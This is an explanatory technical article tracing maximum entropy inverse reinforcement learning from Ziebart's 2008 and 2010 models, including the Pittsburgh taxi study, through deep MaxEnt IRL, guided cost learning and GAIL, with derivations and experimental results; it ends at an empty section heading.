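# How deep learning took up Brian Ziebart's maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

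## Ziebart's maximum entropy model of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns the agent as much reward as possible. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from records of behaviour and infers a reward function that could have produced them. This is useful when people find a task easier to perform than to score, as with driving, and for predicting what a person will do next.

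In 2008 Brian Ziebart, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and three colleagues proposed modelling behaviour as random, with the probability of a course of action rising exponentially with its reward. Ziebart received his doctorate there in 2010 and is now a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Chicago, according to the university's *Brian Ziebart* profile page. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the refined 2010 version of the model the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Between 2015 and 2018 several groups rebuilt the model with neural networks, keeping much of the original mathematics.

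### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. But too many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any data, and doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate someone without determining the correct reward. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. A trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, has total reward θ·f(τ), where f(τ) is the trajectory's feature counts and θ is the unknown weights. A learner that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts must earn the same average reward, whatever θ is. But many policies can produce the same counts, and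 matching an imperfect demonstrator's counts requires a mixture of optimal policies. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among the mixtures.

Maximum-margin planning, a 2006 method, looked for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by a clear margin. Such a reward may not exist if the demonstrators are imperfect or the features miss something they cared about.

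### Matching the features and nothing more

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) kept the feature-matching requirement and added a rule for choosing among the probability distributions over trajectories that satisfy it. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the selected distribution favours no path beyond what matching the demonstrated averages requires.

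The form of the answer follows in a few lines. Maximise the entropy subject to two constraints: the expected features Σ P(τ) f(τ) must equal the demonstrated average f̃, and the probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, λ for the sum) and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

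where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers θ turn out to be the reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e, or about 2.7, times as likely. A clumsy demonstration is improbable under this model but never impossible. The all-zero reward also stops being a universal explanation, because it now predicts that every path is equally likely, and real drivers' routes contradict that.

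Finding θ in this way is the same as choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. When actions have certain outcomes, this likelihood has no false peaks, so an algorithm can simply climb it. The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the model's expected ones:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ D(s) f(s)

Here D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s. If taxi drivers drive on motorways more than the model predicts, the motorway weight goes up.

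The hard part is D(s), since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them with two passes over the states. The backward pass starts with Z(s) = 1 everywhere and repeatedly computes

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′), then Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a)

with the first sum over next states s′ and the second over actions. These numbers collect the exponentiated reward of everything that can follow, and their ratio Z(s,a)/Z(s) is the probability of taking action a. The forward pass starts from the initial state, pushes probability through those choices step by step, and adds up the visits. Each update of θ needs both passes again, which is a heavy burden in large problems.

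Snoswell, Singh and Ye showed in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the published procedure only approximates the visit counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most public implementations had copied that procedure. The researchers' exact version recovered rewards better in experiments, though they grant that the approximation is often good enough for prediction.

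### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart's group wanted to use the model to predict routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the traces to a map of the Pittsburgh area with over 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the remainder and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. Twenty-two features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. To save time, they compared each route with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible path.

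Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end. One competing model predicted the fastest route, and another used maximum-margin planning. In a third, the action-based model, the driver takes each turn with probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward of the best route still available after that turn.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the true route |
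|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL beats the fastest-route guess by a large margin. It beats the action-based model by about one percentage point of distance, a small but statistically significant difference. The last column shows a wider gap between these two models. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt IRL typically gave the true route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did. Its advantage is therefore more in estimating how likely the possible routes are than in predicting the single best one.

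The 78.79% figure is the share of distance the model predicted correctly, and it got only about half of the trips almost entirely right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mistakenly describe the result as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, reported that later adding time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion raised the two figures to 82.6% and 61.0%. The 2008 route-prediction problem was, to its authors' knowledge, the largest IRL problem anyone had tried. The largest that Rawat and Rust know of today is a 2024 Google Maps study, also about routes, with 110 million trips and 360 million parameters.

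### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how their model differs from the action-based model. Three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. At A, the driver can take route 3 directly or take a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2.

The action-based model bases each action's probability on the best outcome that action can lead to. Both actions at A lead to equally good routes, so each gets 50%. The fork then splits one of these halves between routes 1 and 2, which get 25% each, while route 3 keeps 50%. Route 3 is favoured only because of where the junctions lie, and the numbers change for the return trip. This fault, known as label bias, lowers the probability of any route through an area with many turnings. It can make the behaviour with the highest reward less probable than a worse one.

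MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3. Choosing one action at a time gives the same result if each state has the "soft" value V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If every route has a reward of 0, both options at the fork are worth 0, so the fork's soft value is log(1 + 1) = log 2, about 0.69. At A, the branching road is therefore worth log 2 and the direct road 0, so V(A) = log(2 + 1) = log 3. The driver takes the branching road with probability exp(log 2 − log 3) = 2/3 and then each option at the fork with probability 1/2, so each route through the fork has probability 1/3, as does the direct route.

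The additional log 2 is the entropy of the choice still to come, since soft value counts future randomness as well as future reward. Awkwardly, this means that if a mapmaker split one of the three routes into two nearly identical variants, the model would assign half the traffic to that pair instead of a third.

### When outcomes depend on chance

Taking a given road always leads to the same place. In many other problems an action has several possible outcomes, and for these the 2008 paper offered only an approximation, which multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of each chance event along the path. The approximation assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

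The approximation goes wrong in a simple choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays +2 or −2 at even odds. Both are worth 0 on average, but the approximation gives the safe action weight exp(0) = 1 and the gamble weight ½e² + ½e⁻², about 3.76. The model therefore picks the gamble with probability 3.76/4.76, or about 0.79. Of that, 0.78 goes to the single path "gamble and win", although no policy can win more than half the time.

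Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey identified the cause in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). In the approximation, an agent can in effect choose the outcome of a chance event by accepting a penalty equal to the logarithm of that outcome's probability. A large enough reward always outweighs the penalty. Gleave and Toyer give a harsher case, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). In their example, a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 or −100 can look better than a slower path that is certain to lead to the 1.

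In IRL, the approximation distorts the inferred reward. Suppose someone takes the even gamble half the time, and their reward is an unknown multiple θ of the winnings. The approximation fits this behaviour only at θ = 0, which would mean the person did not care about money.

The 2010 remedy was to maximise a different quantity, the causal entropy:

H = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

It measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent has seen so far, and it gives no credit for randomness in the environment. Feature matching stays as before. The solution is a set of "soft Bellman equations", written here with a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards:

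Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first line averages V(s′) over next states, whereas the 2008 approximation uses log E[exp V(s′)], which lets the best outcomes dominate. With the plain average, both actions in the gamble have Q = 0 and the policy picks each with probability 0.5. If outcomes are certain, the two expressions are equal and the equations reduce to the 2008 model. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with an ordinary maximum gives the standard Bellman equation for optimal behaviour.

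Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal version has the smallest worst-case prediction loss, measured in log probability, when states appear one at a time. They compared it with the older treatment of chance on a simulated pursuit game, in which three agents chase or avoid each other on a four-by-four grid and moves often fail. The causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better across six versions of the game. The test shows that the correction matters when chance strongly affects the outcome of moves, but it does not show how well the model describes people, because the players were computer-generated.

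Snoswell and colleagues derived the older formula without the original assumption. They showed that, among the distributions that match the features, it is the closest to the environment's own dynamics, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula therefore gives a principled distribution over trajectories, but an agent that cannot control chance may be unable to produce it.

### Precursors in physics and economics

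Both main ideas in the model predate Ziebart. The physicist Edwin Jaynes set out the maximum entropy principle in 1957, and the economist John Rust reached the same soft equations in the late 1980s. In Rust's dynamic discrete choice models, people always take the best action, but the analyst can't see part of their reward. If those hidden parts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, choices look random from outside and follow the formulas above. Rawat and Rust call the two approaches nearly isomorphic. They differ in the source of the randomness, which is the analyst's ignorance in economics and a built-in preference for varied behaviour in IRL.

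Economists also knew that choices alone do not determine rewards, and maximum entropy does not change this. Rawat and Rust point out that setting r(s,a) = log π(a|s) reproduces any observed policy perfectly. Every soft value is then zero, and the "reward" only restates the behaviour, so it does not help predict what the person would do if the environment changed. The taxi model could hardly represent such a solution because its reward was a weighted sum of 22 road features, but a neural network can represent it easily.

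## Training a neural network reward with deep MaxEnt IRL and guided cost learning

A weighted sum of features rules out trivial rewards, but it also rules out many that people plausibly have. It can penalize every left turn a driver makes, but it can't penalize only left turns at busy junctions unless someone adds that combination as a feature beforehand. A neural network can learn such combinations from the data. In deep MaxEnt IRL, a group at Oxford replaced the sum with a network and kept Ziebart's planning step, which needs a full model of the environment. In guided cost learning, a group at Berkeley replaced the planning step with sampling so that they could train on a real robot.

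### Ziebart's gradient with a network attached

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a network g compute each state's reward from its features: r(s) = g(f(s), θ), where θ now stands for the network's weights. The likelihood of the demonstrations depends on θ only through the rewards, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

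∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂g(f(s), θ)/∂θ

Here μ_D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the model expects to visit it. This difference has the same form whatever kind of function produced the reward. The other factor is the network's gradient, which any deep learning library computes by backpropagation. If g is the weighted sum θ·f(s), its gradient is f(s), and the formula reduces to Ziebart's difference of feature counts. The linear model is a special case, a network with one output and no hidden layers.

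Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the network on the features of every state to get a map of rewards.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for that map to get a policy.
3. Run Ziebart's forward pass with this policy to get the expected visits.
4. Subtract the expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
5. Backpropagate the differences and adjust the weights.

Suppose 90% of the demonstrations pass through one grid cell and the model expects 40%. The error for that cell is +0.5, so the update raises its reward, and usually the reward of cells with similar features too. This sharing makes it harder for the network to reproduce the demonstrations by setting each cell's reward separately. In step 2 the algorithm averages the soft value over next states, so it follows Ziebart's 2010 equations, although Wulfmeier and colleagues cite only the 2008 paper. With a neural network reward, training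 is no longer guaranteed to reach the highest likelihood, because it may stop at a lower local maximum.

### Two artificial grids

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on Objectworld, an existing benchmark in which coloured objects are scattered across a 32×32 grid and the agent can move in four directions or stay put. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within 3 steps of one colour and within 2 of another, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. Other colours don't affect the reward. The demonstrations followed the optimal policy, except that 30% of the actions were random. The researchers scored each learned reward by how much value, measured under the true reward, an agent loses by acting on it.

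The linear model could not capture this reward. The main alternative, Gaussian-process IRL, estimates a state's reward from its similarity to a stored set of reference states. It did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more as the researchers added distracting colours.

They designed a second grid, Binaryworld, to be harder. Each cell is randomly blue or red, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3×3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can peak at four blue cells and drop at five. Similarity between blocks is also a poor guide to reward, because two blocks that differ in a single cell can have opposite rewards. The network clearly outperformed the Gaussian process, which gave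 poor estimates for unseen patterns.

In both tests the researchers supplied well-chosen features. When they gave the network only the raw positions of the objects and used filters that combine values from neighbouring cells, it approached the same accuracy but needed more demonstrations.

These grids have about a thousand cells, and the algorithm has an exact model of what each action does. It needs this model because steps 2 and 3 sweep over the whole environment at every update.

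### How far planning has scaled

The Oxford group soon moved to real driving. For *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner collected over 120 km of driving by 13 people, who steered a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. They split the data into more than 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres. The network took laser-scanner data on a grid of 100×100 cells, which kept the computation for planning manageable. They compared the network's reward map with the hand-made cost map their vehicles were using. They set thresholds so that both maps rejected every path in a set of artificial collision paths. The hand-made map wrongly rejected 44% of the paths that people had driven safely, and the best network rejected 21%. With one scanner slightly misaligned, the figures were 97% and 53%.

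The Google Maps study mentioned earlier, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), scaled planning much further, to a road network of 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues split the network by region and merged road segments where a driver has no choice. To reduce computation, their algorithm computes soft values for only a fixed number of steps around the demonstrated route and assumes the single best path beyond that. With ten steps, it was slightly more accurate than full MaxEnt IRL and trained 70% faster. The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Worldwide, it matched 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. In the blog post *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) also lists a 24% relative gain for two-wheelers as global, but the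 paper had no worldwide data for them.

So the planning branch did scale, but the neural network deserves little of the credit. Barnes and colleagues compared several kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas, all trained with MaxEnt IRL:

| Reward model | Driving routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 45.21% |
| Neural network | 45.44% |
| Separate parameter for each road segment | 49.22% |
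| Neural network plus separate parameters | 50.07% |

The network improved the average log probability of the true route from −4.44 to −3.73. But nearly all of the gain in picking the best route came from letting the model adjust the rewards of individual roads. In Nottingham, for example, it learned that drivers regularly use a road that the map wrongly marked as private. Such a correction is valuable to Google but does not generalize to other roads. Road maps are also an unusually easy setting for planning, because Google already has the map.

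Robotics groups still use the approach in modified forms. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) reuses the 2016 network design, but its training objective has no entropy term. Its small wheeled robot covered 2 km of an unfamiliar urban area with one human intervention. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) still trains an off-road vehicle's cost map on the difference between expert and learner visits, but gets the learner's path from a planner that samples possible paths. In a 1.4 km field trial, the basic learned map needed two interventions, while a more cautious version and a hand-designed formula with coefficients tuned by IRL each needed one. These numbers are too small to rank the methods.

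### Estimating Z from samples

Planning of this kind is impractical for a robot arm handling objects. Its joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no program can sweep over all its states, and nobody has an exact model of how a plate will behave against a rack. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept Ziebart's distribution over trajectories but estimated the partition function by trial. Their formulas use costs, so a trajectory's probability is P(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, and training minimises

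L(θ) = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z

The first term lowers the cost of what the expert did, and log Z stops the network from lowering the cost of everything else as well.

To estimate Z, the algorithm draws M trajectories from a sampler q and divides each term by the probability of drawing it:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q's probability for each trajectory corrects for uneven sampling, so a trajectory that q draws twice as often counts half as much each time.

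Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, with costs 0, 1 and 3. Exponentiating the negative costs gives 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so Z is about 1.42. A sampler that picks each trajectory with probability 1/3 estimates Z correctly on average, but a single draw gives an estimate of 3, 1.10 or 0.15. If the sampler only ever picks the second and third trajectories, its estimate converges to 0.42, and more samples don't correct it. Suppose the expert chose the trajectory with cost 1. Its true probability under the model is 0.37/1.42, or 26%, but the faulty estimate makes it 0.37/0.42, or 88%. The cost function then seems to explain the expert well, although it actually makes the first trajectory the most likely, and no sample drawn in training would reveal the mistake.

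The best sampler draws each trajectory in proportion to exp(−c(τ)), which here means probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Every draw then gives exactly 1.42 (for instance, 1/0.705). But these are the probabilities that the model itself assigns, so the ideal sampler is the MaxEnt policy for the current cost. Reinforcement learning can find it by minimising expected cost minus entropy, because

E_q[c(τ) + log q(τ)] = KL(q‖P) − log Z

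and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is smallest when q equals P.

Fitting the cost requires a good policy, and finding that policy requires the cost. Earlier methods either solved the whole control problem again for every new cost or used a fixed sampler. Finn and colleagues instead alternated small updates to the cost and the policy. The robot runs its current policy a few times, and the algorithm adds the new trajectories to all the earlier ones. It updates the cost network using this pool and the demonstrations, then improves the policy slightly under the new cost. A limit on how far the policy can move in one step keeps it from adapting too much to a bad early estimate of the cost. The method is called guided cost learning because the policy guides the sampling towards low-cost trajectories.

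The researchers had to add demonstrations to the samples in each small training batch, because otherwise the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the estimated Z. They also tested the mathematics on a simulated point mass whose true distribution they knew. Without the entropy term, the policy found the right average path but had no spread around it, while leaving out the importance weights produced far too much spread.

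Later researchers have changed both the sampler and the loss. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) generates trajectories by solving an optimal control problem, and so can use fewer samples. The logarithm of a sum in L prevents learning from each observation as it arrives, so *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) minimises an upper bound on L that is a plain sum.

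### Keeping the cost smooth

A network with thousands of weights can explain a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, and most of them are useless for control. Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory:

Σ [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]²

Costs of 10, 8 and 6 at successive moments incur no penalty, while 10, 9.5 and 6 incur a penalty of 9. The other applies only to demonstrations and reflects the idea that an expert makes steady progress towards a goal:

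Σ [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]²

The progress penalty is intended to make the cost always fall over time, although the formula as printed penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. The smoothness penalty helped in all four simulated settings, and without it a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the four. It suits tasks that end at a target, but would make little sense for walking or patrolling.

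### Plates and almonds

The real-world tests used a PR2, a research robot with arms. In one task, it had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost function that the researchers wrote by hand had produced fast, rough movements that cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, and it could locate the target cup only through its camera. People gave between 25 and 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm by hand, though an appendix lists 20 for the dish task.

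Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, which also estimates Z from samples but does not adapt its sampler. They gave both methods the same kind of neural network cost. They tested guided cost learning in two ways, using either the policy trained alongside the cost or a new policy trained on the finished cost.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained alongside the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
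|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

For the dishes, success meant placing the plate in the correct slot without breaking it. For pouring, the success rate is the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions, so 84.7% is roughly 13 almonds and 34% roughly five. With a simpler cost function that had no hidden layers, no almonds reached the cup.

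Adapting the sampler made a large difference on a real robot, at least on these two tasks. The gap in the pouring results, however, is a problem for a method meant to infer a reward. If the network had learned what good pouring is, a new policy trained on its cost should have poured about as well as the old one. Instead it lost most of the almonds. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally. Training corrects the cost where the policy or the demonstrations provide samples. Elsewhere the network's output is close to arbitrary, and a new policy can enter regions where the cost is wrongly low. The original policy avoided this problem because whenever it entered such a region, its own samples led the next update to raise the cost there.

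As a practical workaround for hard tasks, the researchers suggested keeping the policy and discarding the learned cost function. That works as imitation, but IRL was meant to recover the cost function.

### Guided cost learning as a generative adversarial network

The alternation between a cost and a policy resembles the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that was spreading at the time. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that each sample in a mixture of real and generated ones is real. The discriminator is rewarded for classifying samples correctly, and the generator for producing samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. For imitation, the real samples are the expert's trajectories and the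 generator is the policy.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the resemblance is exact if the discriminator has a particular form. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the expert's density and q the generator's. Image generators usually can't report the probability of their own output, so an ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. A policy can report the probability of its actions. The researchers therefore inserted q directly and used Ziebart's formula for the unknown p:

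D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

In the three-trajectory world, if a policy picks each trajectory with probability 1/3, D is 0.705/(0.705 + 0.333) ≈ 0.68 for the lowest-cost trajectory and 0.10 for the highest-cost one. If the policy matches the model's probabilities, D is 1/2 for all three.

The proof that this GAN and guided cost learning optimise the same objective consists of three facts:

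1. **The discriminator estimates Z.** Treat Z as one more adjustable number in D. Setting the derivative of the classification loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E[exp(−c(τ))/m(τ)], where m(τ) = ½exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½q(τ) and the average runs over an equal mixture of expert and policy trajectories. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function.
2. **The discriminator learns the MaxEnt cost.** With that value of Z, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the cost network's weights equals the gradient of L, the MaxEnt loss.
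3. **The generator learns the MaxEnt policy.** Its loss is E_q[log(1 − D) − log D]. Substituting the formula for D leaves E_q[c(τ) + log q(τ)] + log Z. While the policy trains, log Z is a constant, so the policy minimises expected cost minus entropy, just as the sampler does in guided cost learning.

The match requires the generator's loss to be the sum of two versions then in common use. The importance weights also have to use the current model's estimate of the demonstrations' density, whereas the robot experiments used a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations.

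In theory, including q gives the cost a fixed target, because the discriminator is optimal when exp(−c(τ))/Z equals the expert's density, whatever the policy is. The score from an ordinary discriminator has no such target, because it depends on the policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses an ordinary discriminator to derive a reward for language models from example answers, and its main method keeps refitting the discriminator as the model's answers change.

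The 2016 proof came without experiments, and later tests found that this form of GAN works poorly when D has to judge whole trajectories.

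## Learning the policy alone with GAIL and soft Q-learning

In the almond-pouring experiment, guided cost learning produced a good policy but a poor cost function. Someone who only wants to imitate the expert may not need the cost function. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy results from running IRL and then training an agent on the inferred reward, and found a way to train that policy directly. A year later, soft Q-learning applied Ziebart's policy formula to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the reward. Both methods use his model of how an agent chooses actions without inferring a reward.

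### Imitation as matching visits

Ho and Ermon start from Ziebart's 2010 causal-entropy model. Their formulas use costs. With the signs reversed, the IRL problem is

min over r of { max over π of [H(π) + E_π[r]] − E_expert[r] }

The inner maximisation finds the policy with the highest score under a reward r, where the score is the policy's reward plus its causal entropy H. The outer minimisation finds the r that makes this score exceed the expert's reward by the least.

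Earlier methods limited r to a weighted sum of features or to a particular network. Ho and Ermon allowed any function of state and action, and described each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A policy's expected reward is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in state s gives π(a|s), so each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy.

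Now suppose we maximise the causal entropy under the constraint that ρ(s,a) equals the expert's ρ_E(s,a) for every pair. Attaching a multiplier r(s,a) to each constraint gives

H(ρ) + Σ r(s,a) [ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)]

This is the expression inside the IRL problem. The rewards are therefore the multipliers, or dual variables, of a matching problem, just as the weights θ were in Ziebart's 2008 derivation, but with one constraint per state-action pair instead of one per road feature. IRL finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for them. Because the entropy is strictly concave, the expert's occupancy measure is the only one that is optimal for those multipliers.

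Inferring a reward from the expert's behavior and then computing a policy from that reward is circular, as a choice between two actions shows. If the expert goes left 80% of the time, IRL gives left a reward log 4, or about 1.39, higher than right. The soft-optimal policy for that reward goes left with probability 4/(4 + 1), which is the expert's 80%.

### From a regulariser to a discriminator

Exact matching doesn't work with real data. A few demonstrations leave most state-action pairs in a large environment unvisited, and a learner that matched them exactly could never go anywhere new. Ho and Ermon therefore added a penalty ψ(r), called a regulariser, to the IRL problem. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning then gives the policy that minimises d(ρ, ρ_E) − H(π), where

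d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over r of { Σ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a)] r(s,a) − ψ(r) }

The mismatch d is the largest value, over all reward functions r, of the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, minus the penalty ψ(r). The choice of penalty determines the imitation algorithm. With no penalty, any difference in visits makes d infinite, so the learner must match the expert's visits exactly. If ψ is zero for weighted sums of features with bounded weights and infinite for everything else, d is the distance between the expert's and learner's average feature counts, as in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method. This method scales to large problems, but it can miss behaviour that the features don't capture.

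GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward and is an average over the expert's data:

ψ(r) = E_expert[r − log(1 − exp(−r))]

It is lowest when the expert's actions have a reward of log 2 and rises without limit as their reward approaches zero. Substituting it into d cancels the terms ρ_E·r. Writing r as −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, then leaves

d = max over D of { Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) }

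This is the score of a classifier for distinguishing the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, so D is the discriminator of a generative adversarial network. The best D is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ). Substituting this into d gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, KL(ρ‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), where m is the average of ρ and ρ_E. The divergence is zero only if the learner matches the expert, and it stays finite even if the learner does something the expert never did.

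The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator network to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward and adding λ times the causal entropy.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. Unlike guided cost learning, GAIL does not need to estimate Z, and its discriminator classifies single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

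In the two-action example, suppose the learner starts by going left half the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 for left and 0.29 for right, which gives rewards of 0.96 and 0.34, so the learner shifts to the left. When it reaches the expert's 80%, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for both actions and both rewards are log 2. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) points out that a discriminator trained to optimality outputs 1/2 for both the expert and the learner. Its rewards then no longer distinguish between actions, so they can't be used to retrain the policy if the environment changes.

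### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks. Three were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In the others, the learner moved a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher) or made a simulated body run or walk. They mainly compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. Errors compound in behavioural cloning because a small mistake leads to a state slightly unlike any in the data, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

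The table gives results for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4% / 84% | 101% / 108% |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1% / 95% | 101% / 100% |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0% / 24% | 73% / 102% |
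| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39% / 77% | 76% / 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13% / 59% | 107% / 108% |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82% / 98% | −61% / 89% |

On the first five of these tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. It matched the expert on Humanoid, a body with 17 controls, where cloning stayed below 60%. The clear exception was Reacher, where cloning needed fewer demonstrations and GAIL did worse than random actions when given four demonstrations.

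GAIL needs little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, it learned from as few as 4,000 expert state-action pairs, but it also needed 75 million pairs from its own trial runs, roughly as many as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

The experts were neural network policies that Ho and Ermon had trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. The demonstrations were therefore more consistent than a person's would be, and a network could certainly reproduce them.

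Ho and Ermon also set λ, the weight of the entropy term, to zero on every task except Reacher, where a small positive value helped when demonstrations were few. The maximum entropy principle thus contributed little to GAIL's results, though it was essential to the derivation. Ziebart needed entropy to choose among the many policies that share the same average features. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure doesn't need entropy to choose between policies.

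### Later comparisons of imitation methods

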